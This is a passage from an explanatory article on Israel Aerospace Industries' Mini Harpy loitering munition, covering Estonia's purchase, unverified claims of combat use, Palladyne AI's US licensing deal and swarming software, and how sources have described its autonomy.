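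Neither "man in the loop" nor "autonomous" seems to have come from the announcement. Lappin describes man-in-the-loop guidance, but the news site i-HLS, whose article appears to follow IAI's wording closely, mentions only "detection of broadcast radiation with electro-optical capabilities". MilitaryLeak attributed the man-in-the-loop phrase to a company release, but it published a month after the launch, and its sentence is almost identical to Lappin's in Janes, so it may have copied the phrase from there. Keller's opening sentence has "autonomous" where the headline has "airborne", so "autonomous" may not have been a considered judgement. The labels are poor evidence of how the weapon works, though any one of these articles, read alone, would have given a definite impression.

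At the Bangalore air show, IAI claimed more than one launch customer, or first buyer, for the Mini Harpy, according to Shephard's *Aero India 2019* (2019). Levy also said "thousands of units" had been sold in Israel and abroad, but was referring to the Harpy and Harop, not the Mini Harpy. More than six years later, neither Israel nor IAI had publicly listed any operators of the Mini Harpy, according to Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025* (2025).

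### Estonia's order

The clearest public evidence of a sale comes from Estonia. On 2 May 2023, IAI and the Estonian Centre for Defence Investments, which buys the country's weapons, announced a contract for "long-range loitering munitions". A spokesperson for the centre put its value at over €100 million, Fiorenza reported for Janes in *Estonia orders long-range loitering munitions from IAI*. The contract was one of the most expensive arms purchases Estonia had made.

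Officials would not name the model Estonia was buying. The spokesperson told Janes only that it was buying "products from the IAI family of loitering munitions", and refused to give quantities. However, a mock-up of a Mini Harpy stood at the signing ceremony, and IAI sent out photographs of the Mini Harpy and the Harop with its press release.

FlightGlobal inferred from IAI's imagery that the sale included the Mini Harpy. Aviation Week's *Estonia Acquires Israeli Loitering Munitions* instead named the Harop and the "Mini-Harop". "Mini-Harop" could be a mistake for Mini Harpy, but FlightGlobal lists the Mini Harop as a separate IAI product, so Aviation Week may have meant that one.

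The Mini Harpy is still the most likely candidate, since a defence ministry is unlikely to display a mock-up of a weapon it isn't buying at its own ceremony. The order may well include the Harop too, because Estonia asked for long range, and IAI and Palladyne AI describe the Harpy and Harop as "long-range" but the Mini Harpy as a tactical weapon.

Shephard's *Estonia and IAI sign one of the largest procurement deals* (2023) estimated Estonia's order at 985 Mini Harpys. Shephard noted that the defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, had posed beside a Mini Harpy and tweeted that the contract was worth nine figures. It based the estimate on a contract value of €100 million and its own estimate of the price per munition, which works out at about €101,500.

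That calculation excludes launchers, control stations, spare parts and the training that IAI was to provide. It also excludes any Harops, which are larger and presumably more expensive. Including any of these would lower the number of Mini Harpys. The number could also be higher, because the contract was worth more than €100 million, by an amount that Estonia did not disclose.

Even a rough price is useful, because a loitering munition that runs out of battery without finding a target costs as much as one that hits a radar. At €101,500 each, keeping a Mini Harpy over a spot 100 km away for six hours by sending one after another would cost about €0.5 million if each could fly for two hours, or about €1.7 million if each could fly for only one.

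Estonia bought the weapons mainly for long-range strikes rather than for attacking radars. In IAI's *Estonia has signed a contract with Israel Aerospace Industries*, Pevkur talked about indirect fire, which means hitting targets the crew cannot see, usually with artillery. He said the new weapons would let Estonia "attack the enemy from a longer distance". Estonia began its market research in spring 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and looked at companies from eight countries. Its criteria included precision, robustness and the ability to make many attacks at once.

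A munition with a camera and a 100 km range suits that purpose whether or not it can home on a radar. Estonia's army had mortars and howitzers and was buying six American HIMARS rocket launchers, with missiles that reach 70 to 300 km. Unlike a rocket, which hits coordinates set by its crew, a loitering munition can search for a vehicle that has moved. Estonia may have wanted the anti-radiation seeker as well, but Pevkur didn't mention it.

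IAI expected the first deliveries in 2024, and Estonia planned to form loitering-munition units in 2024 and 2025. Shephard reported that deliveries would "conclude" in 2024, but it seems to have misread IAI's release. Ramil Lipp, who managed the purchase for the Estonian centre, called the market "turbulent" and said that Estonia planned to buy similar weapons with other ranges and capabilities later. Army Recognition reports that IAI has since announced sales from the same family to two more countries, again without naming the types.

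### Has anyone used it in combat?

The Jerusalem Post has said that the Mini Harpy "has been tested in various combat situations since 2019". If so, someone was using it in combat within a year of its unveiling.

The statement is hard to rely on. The newspaper makes it in passing in an article about a different IAI munition, the Rotem, and gives no source, place or user. The same article misdates the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh to 2021 and calls Estonia's loitering munitions cruise missiles. "Tested in combat situations" is also vague, since it could mean strikes on an enemy or flights near a front line in which the munition only sent back video.

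Citing open-source Israeli reporting, Army Recognition wrote in 2025 that the Mini Harpy had been "tested operationally since 2019". The Jerusalem Post used the same year and verb, so Army Recognition is probably repeating its claim, with "combat" softened to "operationally".

The companies selling the Mini Harpy have been more careful in writing than in speech. In their joint announcement of June 2026, Palladyne AI (2026) and IAI called IAI's loitering munitions "combat-proven". But in describing each weapon, they credited the Harpy and Harop with proven effectiveness against air defences and said only that the Mini Harpy draws on their "advanced heritage". This may mean that the Mini Harpy had no combat record to advertise, since a company would normally mention one.

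Two months later, Palladyne AI's chief executive, Ben Wolff, went further on the company's earnings call (Palladyne AI, 2026). After describing all three weapons, he said, "These products have been used in combat". Taken literally, that includes the Mini Harpy, but he was speaking to investors about the family as a whole and had introduced the three as "large, combat-proven systems", which does not describe a 50 kg munition very well. Combat use is quite possible, but none of these statements establishes it.

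### The search for an American buyer

IAI showed the Mini Harpy at the annual exhibition of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) in Washington in October 2025. An agreement with IAI in June 2026 gave Palladyne AI exclusive rights to produce and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States. Reim also reported these terms for Aviation Week in *Palladyne AI To Manufacture IAI’s Loitering Munitions For U.S*. Palladyne is to adapt the weapons to American requirements and make components in the United States, while IAI supplies engineering support and "key subsystems".

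The agreement is a licence to sell and did not come with an order. It is a large undertaking for Palladyne, a small company that expected revenue of $24 million to $27 million in 2026 and had moved into manufacturing only the previous autumn, by buying other firms. Wolff told Breaking Defense that IAI first responded to the idea by saying, "you're an AI company — what do you know about manufacturing?"

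Palladyne's first target was the US Army's Long Range Precision Munition (LRPM) program. In a notice on 7 January 2026, the Army sought a company to deliver a complete munition that could destroy air defences from more than 100 km away. It planned to award a contract in October and eventually build 200 to 600 prototypes, according to Defense Daily's *Army Plans October LRPM Prototype Award*. Breaking Defense put the value at $100 million to $200 million, several times Palladyne's annual revenue.

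The Mini Harpy is a poor match for this notice. The Army asked for a range of more than 100 km, and the Mini Harpy's advertised range is 100 km. At that distance, it has little battery left for searching. The Harpy and Harop, which can fly for up to nine hours, fit the notice much better, and Wolff concentrated on them when he discussed the competition. Palladyne AI markets the Mini Harpy to smaller formations, including Army brigades and the Marines.

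The larger weapons face a different obstacle, because the Army is already testing an LRPM, an armed version of the Altius 700 drone made by the American company Anduril. Roaten (2026), in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, gives its range as about 290 km and describes it as a weapon for divisions, the level above brigades. In early May 2026 the Army fired five of them during an exercise in Morocco, two at once one day and three at once another, with one operator controlling several munitions in flight. Ames (2026), writing on the Army's website, expects units to start receiving the weapon by the end of 2027.

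The January notice asked for a "prime system integrator", and the Army's LRPM consists of the Altius airframe and a government-designed payload. The Army may therefore have been looking for a firm to combine those parts, in which case a finished Israeli munition would have been a poor fit. Wolff evidently thought there was room to compete. The Army does not appear to have announced the October award by early December 2026.

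In June Wolff promoted the partnership as a source of weapons that the United States "can field now", but in August he said the first units could be ready about 18 months after "a clear government demand signal" and the start of work on American production. If both had come on the day of the call, the weapons would have arrived in early 2028, later than the Army expected to begin fielding the Altius. He also told investors in August that Palladyne had bid for more than 20 military programmes of various kinds and might not win any of them.

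### A seeker that nobody has asked for

Wolff told Breaking Defense that the Army did not yet have any requirements for anti-radiation capabilities. Palladyne would offer the radar-homing seeker as an addition to what the Army had asked for, but Wolff was unsure whether anyone would want it.

The LRPM is meant to attack air defences, which depend on radars, but it does not have to detect radar signals itself. Another drone or aircraft can pick up the signal and pass on the radar's position, and the munition then needs only a camera or coordinates. The Army describes the LRPM as part of a "wolfpack" of drones with different payloads, which seems to follow this approach. The United States also has the HARM, a missile that crewed aircraft fire to attack radars directly.

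Wolff argues that the American approach is too expensive. He told investors that a single strike on a mobile or intermittent air-defence system could cost $10 million to $40 million, and that IAI's weapons could do the job for a small fraction of that. He said he had only been told the cost figure and could not confirm it. It is still plausible that IAI's weapons would be cheaper. If Shephard's price estimate is roughly right, $10 million would buy dozens of Mini Harpys, and using them would put no pilot at risk.

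Price isn't the only factor in choosing between a Mini Harpy and an air strike. Aircraft can reach much further than the Mini Harpy's 100 km and carry much more explosive than its 7 kg, and the Mini Harpy can't reach an air-defence battery deep behind the front. It is best suited to attacking a radar close to the front when a brigade doesn't want to wait for the air force, which is roughly how IAI has sold it since 2019.

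### Adding swarming software

Palladyne also wants to add its SwarmOS software to the weapons, which would let them share what their sensors detect and coordinate with one another. Wolff told Breaking Defense that the software could run on the Harpy and Harop's existing hardware. On the August call he said that Palladyne would add it to IAI's systems "where appropriate", but he didn't specify whether that includes the Mini Harpy.

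Two Mini Harpy munitions that detect the same radar from different directions can work out its position by comparing bearings, and a third can already have its camera trained on that position when the signal stops. This would help an operator who wanted to check a target before approving an attack.

The same software could also leave the operator with less to do. Wolff complained that launching 1,000 drones today usually takes 1,000 soldiers, and he presented SwarmOS as the solution. In an Army exercise in the spring of 2026, one soldier used it to command a group of surveillance drones and small bombers, though none of IAI's munitions. If four Mini Harpys dive at once, an operator has about ten seconds over the last kilometre to deal with all four targets.

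Wolff described software that puts "real reasoning and decision-making abilities directly on the drone" and keeps working without a constant link to a remote operator. An operator "defines the mission", and the drones adapt to what they find. Wolff did not say in his prepared remarks whether a person would still have to approve each strike. Palladyne's standard description of its products includes the phrase "human-on-the-loop decision-making", which could mean only that a person has a chance to veto a strike.

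He also distinguished autonomy from "pre-programmed action", in which people have made all the decisions in advance. By that standard the original Harpy, which works through a programmed list of radar types, might not count as autonomous, although it meets the Pentagon's definition. Wolff has a product to sell and an interest in making older weapons sound simple. But a Harpy that reacts to a fixed list is easier to predict than a group of munitions that adjust their plans together, and predictability is much of what critics of autonomous weapons want.

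### The OECD's entry

The Palladyne deal did attract one warning, from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor gathers news reports about AI systems that have caused harm or might do so. OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026), an entry dated 8 June, the day the deal was announced, describes the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy as "autonomous weapon systems, capable of independent target identification and engagement". It also mentions concerns about "potential future harm".

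The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns that material in the monitor does not represent its official views, so it would be wrong to quote the summary as the OECD's verdict on the weapon. The summary also describes no harm done by the Mini Harpy.

The AI-generated summary also describes all three weapons as autonomous, whereas Palladyne and IAI's announcement used that description only for the Harpy and Harop. The companies wrote that those two "are designed for autonomous operation, searching for and engaging hostile targets", and described the Mini Harpy in a separate paragraph by its seekers and users. The label may be correct for the Mini Harpy, since Palladyne AI's sales page advertises a fully autonomous mode for it, but that page is better evidence than the summary.
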